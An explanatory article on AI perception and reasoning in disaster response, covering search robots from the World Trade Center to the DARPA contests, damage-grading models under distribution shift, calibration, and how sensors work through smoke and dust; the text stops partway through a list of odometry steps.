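# AI Perception and Reasoning in Disaster Response and Other Chaotic Environments

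## What a disaster scene asks of an AI system

Disaster response is the work of finding, rescuing and treating people after an earthquake, storm, fire, explosion or other event too large for the usual emergency services. AI systems turn sensor data into something responders can use, such as a map, the position of a possible survivor, a damage grade for a house or a suggestion about where to search next. The software may run aboard drones and ground robots or on a laptop that receives their images. Unlike most applied AI, it has to work where buildings have lost their shape, dust or heat impairs the sensors, and the people waiting for an answer may have only minutes.

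### Chaotic and unstructured environments

Roboticists call an environment structured when its layout is regular enough for a machine to rely on, as in a corridor with a smooth floor. *Trial by Fire* (2004), Murphy's account of taking robots into the ruins of the World Trade Center in September 2001, contrasts such places with rubble. In rubble, obstacles are so dense that a robot often cannot go around them, hazards lie above it as well as below, and it will probably have to descend vertically at some point.

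"Chaotic" is a looser word. *Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, an overview from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), applies it to the conditions in which a handful of medics must decide whom to treat first. In practice it means that scenes differ widely from one another, that the usual patterns don't hold within a scene, and that the scene changes during the work.

The World Trade Center had all of these. Most commercial buildings are concrete reinforced with steel, but the towers were mainly steel, which rescue teams had not trained to handle. Corridors and stairwells no longer led anywhere. The passages into the pile were often hollow steel beams, 30 by 60 centimetres in cross-section and more than 10 metres long. Conditions also changed by the hour. Rain washed away the scent that search dogs follow, and a crane once opened a network of tunnels that searchers had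 just 20 minutes to explore before the cranes started again.

Disaster scenes are chaotic only in the everyday sense. In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow so fast that long-range prediction fails, as with the weather. The difficulty at a collapsed building is more basic, because nobody knows the present state of the structure and earlier collapses are a poor guide to it.

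### The jobs

The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG), a network under the United Nations, publishes the guidelines that international teams follow at collapsed buildings. INSARAG (2020) divides the work into five levels. In the first, a wide area assessment, teams survey the whole affected area without stopping to rescue anyone. In the second, a worksite assessment, they identify the buildings where a live rescue looks possible. The third is rapid search and rescue, which usually takes a few hours per site. The fourth is a full search of the deeper voids, and the fifth is recovery of the dead. In a large disaster, different districts will be at different levels at the same time.

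AI systems have taken on parts of this work, and of the medical work beside it:

- Mapping: building a picture of what now stands, what blocks the roads and where the hazards are. During the wide area assessment, coordinators use such a picture to divide a city into sectors.
- Finding people, whether under rubble, in vehicles or in the open.
- Grading damage to buildings and roads. A system from Texas A&M University sorts through the drone imagery of a large neighbourhood in about four minutes on a laptop; Florida used it after Hurricane Debby, and Florida and Pennsylvania after Hurricane Helene.
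- Triage, or sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. DARPA envisages a first pass with sensors on drones or robots, which point medics to the most urgent cases, and a later one with sensors attached to the casualties.
- Advising on routes and priorities: which road to take, which building to search first, which team to send.

INSARAG also uses "triage" for buildings. Category A sites have confirmed live victims whom a team could free within 12 hours. Category B sites also have confirmed live victims, but the rescue would take longer. Category C sites have possible live victims, and category D sites have only dead ones. Teams are to finish every site with confirmed survivors before starting on those with possible ones. If coordinators accepted a detector's false alarm as confirmation, teams would therefore work on that building before any category C site.

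### One search, from sensor to decision

On the evening of 18 September 2001, a federal rescue team, Virginia Task Force 2, asked for robots to examine a void in the remains of the second tower. Two operators brought two shoebox-sized tracked robots, each on a cable that carried power, commands and video. The first broke down after about six and a half minutes of searching, and its replacement lasted about as long. The team searched for only 13 minutes in a 12-hour shift.

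Perception is the step from raw sensor data to a statement about the world, such as "this patch of the image is a person." At the World Trade Center, people did this by eye, watching video from a camera a few inches off the ground. A beam they looked into held three sets of remains. Several task force members watched the footage repeatedly and identified one of them, a torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the others, a head and a hand, when they reviewed the tapes later. Murphy cites fatigue as a likely contributor to the oversight. Nobody can say how many more remains the searchers missed, because there was no independent record to check against.

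State estimation is working out where the robot is and how it is moving. Rescuers need this because a find is of little use if they can't tell where to dig. These small robots had no instruments for state estimation, so the operators judged distance by how much cable had gone into the hole.

Reasoning combines the two with whatever else responders know. The engineers expected survivable spaces only in the basements, so the searchers wanted to know whether a void led downward as well as whether anyone was in it. Action follows, by both the robot and the people. On another run, a robot travelled from street level down to a boiler room and snagged its cable on the way back. Because the void looked promising, rescuers shored it up, climbed in and retrieved the robot along the way.

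In 2001, people carried out all of those steps. Twenty years later, software carried out most of them in the Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA contest held in tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari et al., 2022) describes four-legged robots that detected objects with neural networks, placed them on maps they built while walking, and chose their own routes. One human supervisor assigned search areas and decided which finds to report.

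The research community follows the same division of labour. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) lists perception, estimation, planning, control, manipulation and field robotics as separate subfields, while noting that many real tasks span several of them. Tasks at a disaster scene nearly always do. In the Subterranean Challenge, for example, a robot that correctly recognised a backpack scored no points for it unless its report placed the backpack within 5 metres of its true position.

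### What goes missing at the scene

Robots at a disaster scene usually lose satellite positioning first, because dense debris blocks the signal. The standard fallback is odometry, which uses a robot's own sensors to estimate how far and in which direction it has moved. The Solem, one of the robots used at the World Trade Center, had odometry, but the terrain was so rough that the readings quickly became meaningless.

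The Solem was also the only wireless robot that searchers sent into the pile. Its radio link suffered 1 minute 40 seconds of intermittent dropout and failed permanently seven minutes into the run, when the robot was an estimated 9 to 12 metres from the entrance. The safety rope snapped when the operators tried to pull the robot out. Team CERBERUS planned for lost contact. Its supervisor let robots explore beyond radio range for between 5 and 13 minutes, after which they had to turn back and deliver what they had found. This keeps the robots working without a radio link but delays their reports.

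A disaster scene can be both dark and dusty. *NeBula* (2021), an account of the rival Team CoSTAR's system, lists complete darkness and dust among the conditions of the underground course. In a collapsed building, grey dust coats everything, including people, so a patch of colour may be a survivor who has shaken some off or is bleeding. Thermal cameras can normally detect people's body heat despite the dust. At the World Trade Center, the interior of the pile was so hot that thermal cameras were no help, so they could not make up for the failure of ordinary cameras.

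Existing maps show the place as it was before the disaster, and new maps made on site can be wrong. Team CERBERUS used software that merged its robots' maps by matching camera images, but a featureless entrance produced so many false matches that the merged map was skewed. The supervisor instead relied mainly on each robot's own estimate of its position.

Time is short at every step. The average robot run in a World Trade Center void lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds, and rescuers walked away from robots that took too long to start. Operators learned to keep the robots powered on, so that an image arrived less than two minutes after someone pointed at a hole. Engineers now use the term "data-to-decision time" for the time between collecting data in the field and a responder making a decision based on them.

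The last shortage is of labelled examples, the images with correct answers attached that most models learn from. To train its damage-grading system, Texas A&M University gathered drone imagery from ten disasters and enlisted 130 high school students to help label 21,700 buildings. Even then, data from the next storm may differ from the data the model was trained on, a problem called distribution shift.

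### Precision, recall and calibration

Precision is the share of reported finds that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that are found. In the competition that Team CERBERUS won, the organisers placed 40 objects on the course, including mannequins, phones and backpacks, and allowed each team 45 reports. CERBERUS used all 45 and scored with 23, so its precision was about 51% and its recall was 57.5%.

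| | Object on the course | No matching object |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 23 | 22 |
| Not reported | 17 | no meaningful count |

Precision was 23/45, or 51%, and recall was 23/40, or 57.5%. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.54. The empty cell is typical of search problems, because nobody can count the places where there was nothing to find and nothing was reported. Plain accuracy therefore means little here. These figures describe the combined performance of the robots and their supervisor, under rules where a wrong report used up only one of the 45 attempts. In a real search, a wrong report could waste hours of a rescue team's time.

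A search system has to conserve its operator's attention as well as its battery. Raising its recall usually lowers its precision, which gives the operator more false reports to check. CERBERUS's robots carried carbon dioxide sensors to find gas-filled rooms, and the team set the alarm at 1,500 parts per million, half the 3,000 in the official specification, hoping to detect leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor, who was also directing the other robots, had to work through the queue and scored no points between the 15th and the 33rd minute. Tranzatto and colleagues attribute the problem to the low threshold.

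When there are several classes, as in damage grading, researchers often report macro F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Suppose 90 of 100 houses are intact and 10 are destroyed, and a model labels every house intact. Its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 score is 0.95 for intact houses and zero for destroyed ones, so its macro F1 is 0.47, which better reflects its failure to identify any destroyed houses.

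A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident, and a coordinator who ranks buildings by its confidence scores may send teams to the wrong ones. A model can have good precision and recall and still be badly calibrated.

### A short history of disaster robotics

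The World Trade Center response in 2001 was the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. Up to 21 September, rescuers called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those occasions, in eight voids. The robots found remains but no survivors. They could go 5 to 20 metres into the pile, compared with about 2 metres for a camera on a pole. A year earlier, a prototype robot had demonstrated software that flagged skin colour, heat and movement, but the software would not run on that robot's successor. Later robots are more capable but no smaller. The legged robots of 2021 could map and explore on their own, but they would not have fitted inside the steel beams at the site.

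Small drones followed after Hurricane Katrina. Murphy's group, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), made the first flights on 31 August and 1 September 2005, according to CRASAR's *Katrina* (2015), and later flew 32 missions to inspect damaged structures. *USF Deploys Mini Unmanned Search Aircraft After Katrina* (2005) describes one hand-launched aircraft that resembled a four-foot model aeroplane and sent back video and thermal images from 100 to 1,000 feet. The group kept using drones, and *22 Drones Deployments or Assists Since 2005* (Murphy, 2022) lists ten hurricanes, four floods and two building collapses among its missions. People watched the Katrina video themselves, whereas damage-grading models now make the first assessment of the imagery.

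DARPA launched its Robotics Challenge in response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, where radiation kept people out. Pellerin (2015), in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, reported that 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as turning valves and climbing stairs, over a deliberately degraded radio link. The South Korean team KAIST won, but the contest became better known for the robots' falls. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, collected the teams' own explanations. All of the top six teams had made major operator errors. Small departures from practice conditions also caused problems. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with, and another team's robot misjudged the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that no robot there could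 have coped with Fukushima. Of the teams that attempted every task, they thought only two, including their own, would have been useful in a real emergency.

The Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, shifted the emphasis from handling tools to exploring unknown ground. Two teams tied on 23 points, and CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point earlier. The result showed that one person could supervise several largely autonomous robots without satellite positioning or reliable radio. But this was a test in which teams searched for objects from a published list, and CERBERUS's four robots were each operational for 31% to 69% of their time on the course.

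Newer contests have since replaced earlier ones. XPRIZE (2026) named the awardees of an $11 million wildfire competition in September 2026. DARPA turned to casualties with its Triage Challenge. Violante reported in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (2026) that a University of Maryland team won the final, using drones and three walking robots in a simulated tornado with 54 victims.

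## Why trained models get worse at a disaster

A model that grades damage well on test images from the disasters it was trained on often does much worse on a new disaster. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) measured this gap on two collections of satellite images, xView2 and BRIGHT. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the recall on damaged and undamaged areas, so guessing scores 0.5. The models averaged about 0.81 when the test images came from the same disasters as the training images. On disasters missing from the training data, they averaged 0.64 on xView2 and 0.57 on BRIGHT.

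This is distribution shift at work, and the remedy depends on what has shifted. A builder or assessor can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Test the model on unused images from the training disasters. If it fails there too, shift is not the main problem. Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, had such a case. Their model found no damage from an earthquake in Mexico even after training on images of it, because pixels 10 metres wide can't show scattered damage to small buildings.
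2. Look at the raw data from the new event for smoke, blur, coarser pixels and map outlines that miss the buildings.
3. Label a random sample of the new buildings by hand and compare the share in each class with the share in training.
4. If the shares differ, apply the prior correction derived below and check the corrected probabilities against the sample.
5. If errors remain on clear images, remove the evidence of damage and test again. Any accuracy that survives must come from something else.

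### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as an aerial photograph of a house, and y its correct label. Let p denote probabilities in the training data and q those at the new disaster.

- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). The images look different, but any given image still has the same correct answer. For example, a model that learned from suburbs with pitched shingle roofs may now receive a city of flat concrete ones.
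- Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y). Each class looks as it did before, but the proportions have changed. A weak hurricane destroys fewer houses than a strong one, even if a destroyed house looks the same after either.
- Concept shift: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The same image now has a different correct answer. After a hurricane, a house with an intact roof is usually still standing. After an earthquake, the storeys beneath that roof may have collapsed.

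Some researchers add semantic shift, in which a new class appears. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) describes how to simulate this by training a model on nine of ten land-cover classes and testing it on the tenth, for which the model has no correct label. A road-blockage classifier whose only labels are "water" and "fallen tree" would have the same problem with a lava flow.

Real disasters usually mix these kinds of shift. *BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared how strongly intact, damaged and destroyed buildings reflected radar in different disasters. The patterns for damaged and destroyed buildings differed even between disasters of the same type, possibly because of building materials, street layout or the angle of the radar. This rules out pure label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same from one event to the next.

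### Correcting for a different share of destroyed buildings

Pure label shift has an exact correction. By Bayes' rule, a well-calibrated model's output on the training distribution is

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x).

At the new disaster, the right output is

q(y|x) = q(x|y) × q(y) / q(x).

Under label shift q(x|y) = p(x|y), so dividing the second equation by the first gives

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × [q(y) / p(y)] × [p(x) / q(x)].

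The last factor is the same for every class, so we only need to multiply each class's probability by q(y)/p(y) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of the buildings in training were destroyed, but only 2% are destroyed at the new event. The model gives a building at the new event a 50% chance of being destroyed. The weight for "destroyed" is 0.5 × 0.02/0.20 = 0.05, and the weight for "not destroyed" is 0.5 × 0.98/0.80 = 0.6125. The corrected probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6125), or about 7.5%. A coordinator should therefore expect seven or eight of every 100 buildings with that score to be destroyed, rather than 50.

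With two classes, the correction multiplies every building's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. It matters for counting destroyed buildings and for any rule that sends a team when a building's predicted probability of being destroyed exceeds a fixed threshold.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of q(y). If 5% of buildings are destroyed instead of 2%, the same 50% becomes about 17%. A sample of 200 buildings with four destroyed is too small to reliably distinguish 2% from 5%. The correct p(y) is the class's share of the examples used in training, which may differ from its share of the dataset. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) sampled their drone images so that each of five damage classes made up about 20% of the training examples, however rare it was in the original data.

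### Causes that the definitions miss

Input corruption is damage to the data a model receives. After the 2023 wildfire on Maui, smoke hid the ground in a satellite photograph, while a radar image of the same area clearly showed the burned buildings. Thin haze is a form of covariate shift, because a model can still recover the correct label from the image. When smoke completely hides a house, the image contains no information about the house's condition, and more training on clear images can't restore it.

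A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence for it. A building detector may depend on the regular outline of an intact roof, which a collapsed building lacks. A road detector may depend on lane markings, which mud covers. A person detector may depend on an upright posture, which someone trapped under a beam doesn't have. Such features tend to be missing in the cases that matter most to rescuers.

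Shibli and colleagues looked for shortcuts by withholding evidence from models that had to decide whether an image tile contained at least one damaged building. A classifier that received only the number of buildings in the tile, and no image, scored 0.629 on unseen xView2 disasters and 0.653 on unseen BRIGHT ones. On BRIGHT, this beat the 0.568 that models achieved with images from before and after the disaster. Counting works because a tile with more buildings is more likely to contain a damaged one. If each building independently has a 2% chance of damage, a tile with one building has a 2% chance of containing damage, and a tile with 50 buildings has a 64% chance.

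Images from before the disaster, which can't show any damage, scored 0.577 and 0.571 on their own. Pairing each "before" image with an "after" image of a different place in the same disaster, with the same label, lowered the xView2 score only from 0.638 to 0.617. As Shibli and colleagues point out, these tests show which information predicts the label, and some of that information is legitimate. Dense districts are more likely to contain a damaged building, but that doesn't tell a rescue team which building is damaged. The BRIGHT scores may understate what radar can do, because the models had to treat radar as an ordinary colour image.

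Outdated or misaligned maps cause errors even when the images are good. Many systems take building outlines from an existing map and grade the damage inside each one. If a flood has carried a house away or the map is a few metres off, the model grades bare ground or the neighbour's roof.

Finally, errors can occur together because one cause affects every input. Suppose a model wrongly grades each of 1,000 buildings with probability 10%. The variance of the number of errors is n × e × (1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of buildings, e the error rate and ρ the correlation between the errors on any two buildings. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 9.5, so the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 95, so one disaster may have hardly any errors while the next has 300.

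Checking one model against another also becomes less reliable in a disaster. Two detectors that each miss 10% of survivors would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent. But if the same smoke hides survivors from both detectors, they could both miss the same 10%.

### Training on some disasters and testing on others

The most direct test of transfer is to train a model on some disasters and test it on others. Three research groups have compared this with the more common random split, which can put images from the same disaster in both the training and test sets.

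Shibli and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Dietrich and colleagues used free images of 16 disasters from the European Sentinel satellites. Their score is weighted 30% on finding buildings and 70% on telling damaged buildings from intact ones. Chen and colleagues used mean intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

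| Study | Model | Measure | Familiar disasters | Unseen disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shibli and colleagues, xView2 | Average of four encoders | Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.638 |
| Shibli and colleagues, BRIGHT | Average of four encoders | Balanced accuracy | 0.818 | 0.568 |
| Dietrich and colleagues | U-Net | Combined F1 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| Dietrich and colleagues | ChangeMamba | Combined F1 | 0.800 | 0.655 |
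| Dietrich and colleagues | Prithvi | Combined F1 | 0.764 | 0.634 |
| Dietrich and colleagues | DOFA | Combined F1 | 0.723 | 0.533 |
| Chen and colleagues | ChangeMamba | Mean IoU | 0.514 | 0.394 |

Every model was less accurate on disasters it had not seen in training. ChangeMamba, a complex recent design, was the best of Dietrich and colleagues' models on familiar disasters but fell behind the plain U-Net on new ones. They suspect that it memorised details of particular places. Some of the gap between familiar and new disasters comes from the choice of test images, since the two splits test on different disasters. The score for a volcanic eruption in Guatemala was higher on the unseen-disaster split because the familiar test set had only five images of it, all difficult.

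How well a model transfers also depends on the hazard. Dietrich and colleagues trained a U-Net on one Californian wildfire and tested it on another, where it scored 0.746. A model trained on many disasters scored 0.747 on the same fire. When they repeated the experiment with hurricanes, the U-Net trained on a single hurricane scored 0.143 and the model with broader training scored 0.403. Fire changes the colour of large continuous areas, whereas hurricane damage is patchier.

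*Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) reports favourable results for SIREN, a system that combines neural networks with explicit rules. Its developers used it to count destroyed buildings after Hurricane Ian and the 2025 Los Angeles fires without any training on those events, and compared the counts with independent damage records. They conclude that it can support rapid assessment of new disasters. However, the total can be close even when individual buildings are misclassified, because false alarms and misses cancel out. These errors matter more for choosing which houses to search than for estimating how much aid to send.

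Developers also can't choose between versions of a model in the usual way when a disaster is new. They normally keep the version that scores best on a validation set, but nobody has labels for the new event yet. Chen and colleagues found that the version that scored best on old disasters often scored well below the best one on the new disaster. The best of five standard methods for adapting a model with unlabelled images raised mean IoU by only 0.7 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 2.4.

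### Tests with corrupted images

To isolate the effect of input corruption, researchers degrade clean test images by a known amount. The scene and the correct label stay the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from the degradation. ImageNet-C (2019) applies noise, blur, fog and other effects to everyday photographs at five strengths. WILDS (2021) tests models on real changes, such as images from hospitals or countries absent from the training data. Testing on real changes matters because *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had shown that fixes for synthetic corruption gave little or no consistent gain on real data.

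Both approaches have since been extended to images taken from above. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) covers real shifts, with tests for object detectors across disasters, regions and climate zones.

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 kinds of synthetic corruption to high-resolution images. When models had to name the type of scene, the accuracy of a model called RVSA fell from 84.6% to an average of 55.3%, while that of VHM, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), fell only from 80.6% to 76.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to match images with text produces broader features than learning to fill in missing pixels. But when models had to label every pixel, which is closer to damage mapping, those that had learned by filling in missing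 pixels scored higher, even on corrupted images.

*RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) bases its image corruptions on the published specifications of two satellite programmes. Blur combined with pixels four times as wide lowered models' scores by an average of 32.8% relative to their scores on clean images. Heavy noise lowered them by 10.3%, a 15% error in brightness by 4.6%, and a two-pixel misalignment between colour bands by 2.1%.

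No model was robust to every defect. On one dataset, DINOv3-Sat lost 81% of its score to the coarser pixels and 0.5% to the brightness error, while RAMEN lost 16% and 17.5% respectively. Combined defects could lower a score by up to 38 percentage points more than the worst of them alone. Testing one defect at a time can therefore seriously underestimate the effect of an image being hazy, blurred and badly exposed at once.

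Training on degraded images helped where the images still contained the necessary information. On one dataset, Faruk and colleagues retrained the final classifier this way and cut the loss from heavy noise from 15.6% to 3.7%. The loss from coarse pixels fell from 52.1% to 19.7%, which is still large even though the developers had anticipated these corruptions.

### Why confidence stays high

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and turn the scores into percentages with a function called softmax. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The formula doesn't measure how far an image is from the training data, so an unfamiliar image can produce a large difference by accident and get a high confidence. The percentages must also add up to 100 over the known classes, even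 if none of them fits.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by adding artificial cloud to four sets of aerial and satellite images. Across 16 encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 at the third of five cloud levels and 0.15 at the fifth. Confidence fell much less. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 0.04 on clear images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the encoder, and the models were almost always overconfident.

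The encoders may partly explain the overconfidence. When images were corrupted, features from encoders trained on satellite and aerial images changed less than features from encoders trained on ordinary photographs. The classifier that uses these features then receives little that would lower its confidence. This is a correlation across a small number of models, and the Panopticon encoder was an exception, since its features barely changed but it was the least overconfident of all.

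The common repairs did not restore calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant fit on clean images, left the calibration error of the satellite-trained encoders at 0.40 at the third cloud level. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat, but at the heaviest cloud level it made at least one encoder worse. All five classifiers use the same encoder's features, so they can easily share its errors. Abstention, which lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is low, stopped helping because many of the wrong answers were confident. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signs of shift in the internal features instead.

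### How an early error reaches the map and the plan

Damage mapping usually has several stages, and each one takes the previous one's output as given. In Dietrich and colleagues' two-step system, one network finds the buildings and another grades their damage. If the first network misses a house, the second can't add it to the damage map.

On unseen disasters, ChangeMamba's F1 score for finding buildings fell from 0.651 to 0.362, while its F1 for grading damage within the true building outlines fell only from 0.863 to 0.780. Finding buildings has less than a third of the weight in the combined score but accounts for about 60% of the loss, so someone who saw only the combined score might try to improve the wrong network.

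Manzini and colleagues encountered misaligned building outlines in the field after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. Their software adds up the pixel grades inside each outline, and misalignment cut its performance by at least 39.1%. People had to move the outlines by hand, which lengthened the time between collecting data and making decisions. An error in a robot's estimate of its own position, such as one caused by lidar degeneracy, similarly displaces everything the robot then adds to the map.

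Planning can make such an error permanent. If the map stores only labels such as "intact" or "passable", a route planner can't distinguish a firm finding from a guess. A street wrongly marked intact goes to the bottom of the search list, so no drone returns to take the image that would reveal the mistake.

### Do large pretrained models remove the problem?

Foundation models learn general features from very large image collections before anyone trains them for a particular task. Researchers hope this broad training will cover the next disaster.

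There is some evidence that pretraining helps models cope with unfamiliar conditions. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, found that ordinary training on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text, beat recent methods designed for transfer between regions. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026), in *MMEarth-Bench*, report that pretraining tends to improve robustness when labelled data are limited. In Dietrich and colleagues' hurricane experiment, with only one storm to learn from, the pretrained models Prithvi and DOFA scored 0.271 and 0.255, against 0.143 for the U-Net, though all three scores are too low to be useful.

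The evidence against foundation models being more robust is stronger. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026), a benchmark of real shifts, tested eight foundation models for satellite imagery on 11 tasks. The models did about 20% worse outside their training conditions, whatever their size, design or pretraining, and were about as robust as models trained from scratch for a single task. When the training data covered many disasters, the small U-Net also beat Prithvi and DOFA on new ones.

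Most of these experiments froze the foundation model and trained only a small part on top, which may not bring out its full ability, but Doerksen and Kerner found a similar loss whichever way they fine-tuned the models. The results concern specialised models for satellite images and don't show how the largest general-purpose models would do. For damage mapping, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods up to and including foundation models and still describes transfer to unseen events and regions as an open difficulty. Pretraining is a sensible starting point when labels are scarce, but the model still needs to be tested on a disaster it has never trained on.

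### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scores even on familiar disasters | The sensor can't show the damage | See whether a trained person can find it in the same image |
| Sensible ranking of buildings, but far too many counted as destroyed | Label shift | Label a random sample by hand and apply the prior correction |
| Errors mostly on unfamiliar types of building, in clear images | Covariate shift | Score each building type and region separately |
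| Familiar-looking images, but one class is consistently wrong | Concept shift | Compare the labels with inspections on the ground |
| Errors mostly in smoky, blurred or coarse images | Input corruption | Degrade clean images in the same way, including combinations, and measure the loss |
| Almost the same score without the "after" image | Shortcut | Test with the "before" image alone and with the building count alone, on an unseen disaster |
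| Grades that fit the house next door | Stale or misaligned map | Lay the outlines over the new images |
| A whole district wrong at once, with several models agreeing | One cause behind all the errors | Compare with a different kind of sensor or a report from the ground |
| High confidence, but spot checks fail | Overconfidence under shift | Compare confidence with accuracy on the hand-labelled sample |

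## Seeing and keeping position through smoke, dust and darkness

Smoke that hides a person from a camera may not hide them from a sensor that works at a different wavelength. The choice of sensor also affects whether a robot can track its own position, because the robot estimates its movement by comparing successive measurements of its surroundings.

### Particle size and wavelength

How strongly a particle scatters a wave depends on the particle's size relative to the wavelength. Physicists compare them using the size parameter, π × particle diameter / wavelength. The wave passes almost undisturbed when this is far below 1 and is strongly scattered when it is around 1 or higher. The table assumes a smoke particle 0.3 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), a dust grain of 20 micrometres and a raindrop of 2 millimetres, though real smoke, dust and rain contain a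 wide range of sizes.

| Particle | Camera (0.55 µm) | Lidar (0.905 µm) | Thermal camera (10 µm) | Radar (5 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| Dust | 114 | 69 | 6.3 | 0.01 |
| Rain | 11,000 | 6,900 | 630 | 1.3 |

Dense smoke blocks ordinary cameras and lidar, but thermal radiation mostly gets through. *SmokeSeer* (2025), a method for removing smoke from images, treats scattering as negligible at thermal wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Hot smoke close to the fire can still interfere with a thermal image because it glows. Coarse dust is larger than the thermal wavelength, so thermal cameras have much less of an advantage in a dense dust cloud. Raindrops are about as large as a radar wavelength, but they are so sparse that radar loses little signal over a few tens of metres.

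Distance matters too. The share of light that crosses a distance d is t = e^(−βd), where β is larger in denser smoke. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-LIVWO*, use this in a standard model of a hazy image:

observed brightness = true brightness × t + brightness of the smoke × (1 − t).

As t, the share of light that makes it through the smoke from the scene to the camera, falls, the image fades towards a uniform grey. Estimates of the average t in a coal-mine tunnel were 0.88 in clear air and 0.02 in the thickest smoke, which leaves only 2% of the original contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the smoke twice, so its surviving share is t². If t is 0.4, only 16% survives. The smoke also reflects some of the pulse back before it reaches a surface, which puts false points in mid-air in the lidar data.

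Radar's long wavelength limits the detail it can capture. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so at a wavelength of 5 millimetres, an antenna would have to be 29 centimetres wide to separate objects one degree apart. The radars on small robots are far smaller. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes these radars' output as a few scattered, flickering points with no recognisable structure. Waves that bounce off several surfaces before returning add phantom objects.

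| Sensor | Smoke | Airborne dust | Rain | Darkness | What it lacks even in clear air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Contrast fades quickly | Contrast fades quickly | Streaks, and drops on the lens | Needs a lamp, whose light smoke and dust reflect back | Direct measurement of distance |
| Lidar | Shorter range, false points | Shorter range, false points | Some false points | No effect | Colour, and a position fix along smooth tunnels |
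| Thermal camera | Clear view, except near the fire | Poor in dense, coarse dust | Wet surfaces look alike | No effect | Colour, the view through glass, and objects at the same temperature as their surroundings |
| Millimetre-wave radar | Little effect | Little effect | Small loss at short range | No effect | Fine detail |

Cheap robots often carry a depth camera, which calculates distance by comparing two infrared images. Matching the images requires surface texture, so the camera projects a pattern to add some, but direct sunlight can wash the pattern out. Chandra, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robotic Perception and Adaptability through Sensor Fusion and Origami-Inspired Designs*, filled in missing distances with a small lidar that scans a single plane and costs about $100. The share of pixels without a valid distance fell from 21% to 11% in a blank-walled corridor and from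 48% to 18% in sunlight, averaged over three runs with each set of sensors. They did not measure the accuracy of the depth images or test in smoke.

*VULCAN* (2026), a design for robots in indoor fires, combines colour, depth and thermal images with radar. Flickering flames, drifting smoke and thermal artefacts create false points, so the software discards points with few neighbours. This filter could also remove a real object that produces only one or two radar returns.

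### How lidar-inertial odometry works

The standard way to track a robot's position without satellites combines lidar with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. The software repeats these steps for every scan:

1. Predict the motion. It adds up the IMU's readings, often 200 a second, to estimate how far the robot has moved and turned since the last scan.
2. Straighten the scan. The robot moves while the lidar sweeps, so the software shifts each point to where it would have appeared at a single instant.
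3. Match points to surfaces. It places the scan in the map at the predicted position and finds the nearest mapped surface for each point.
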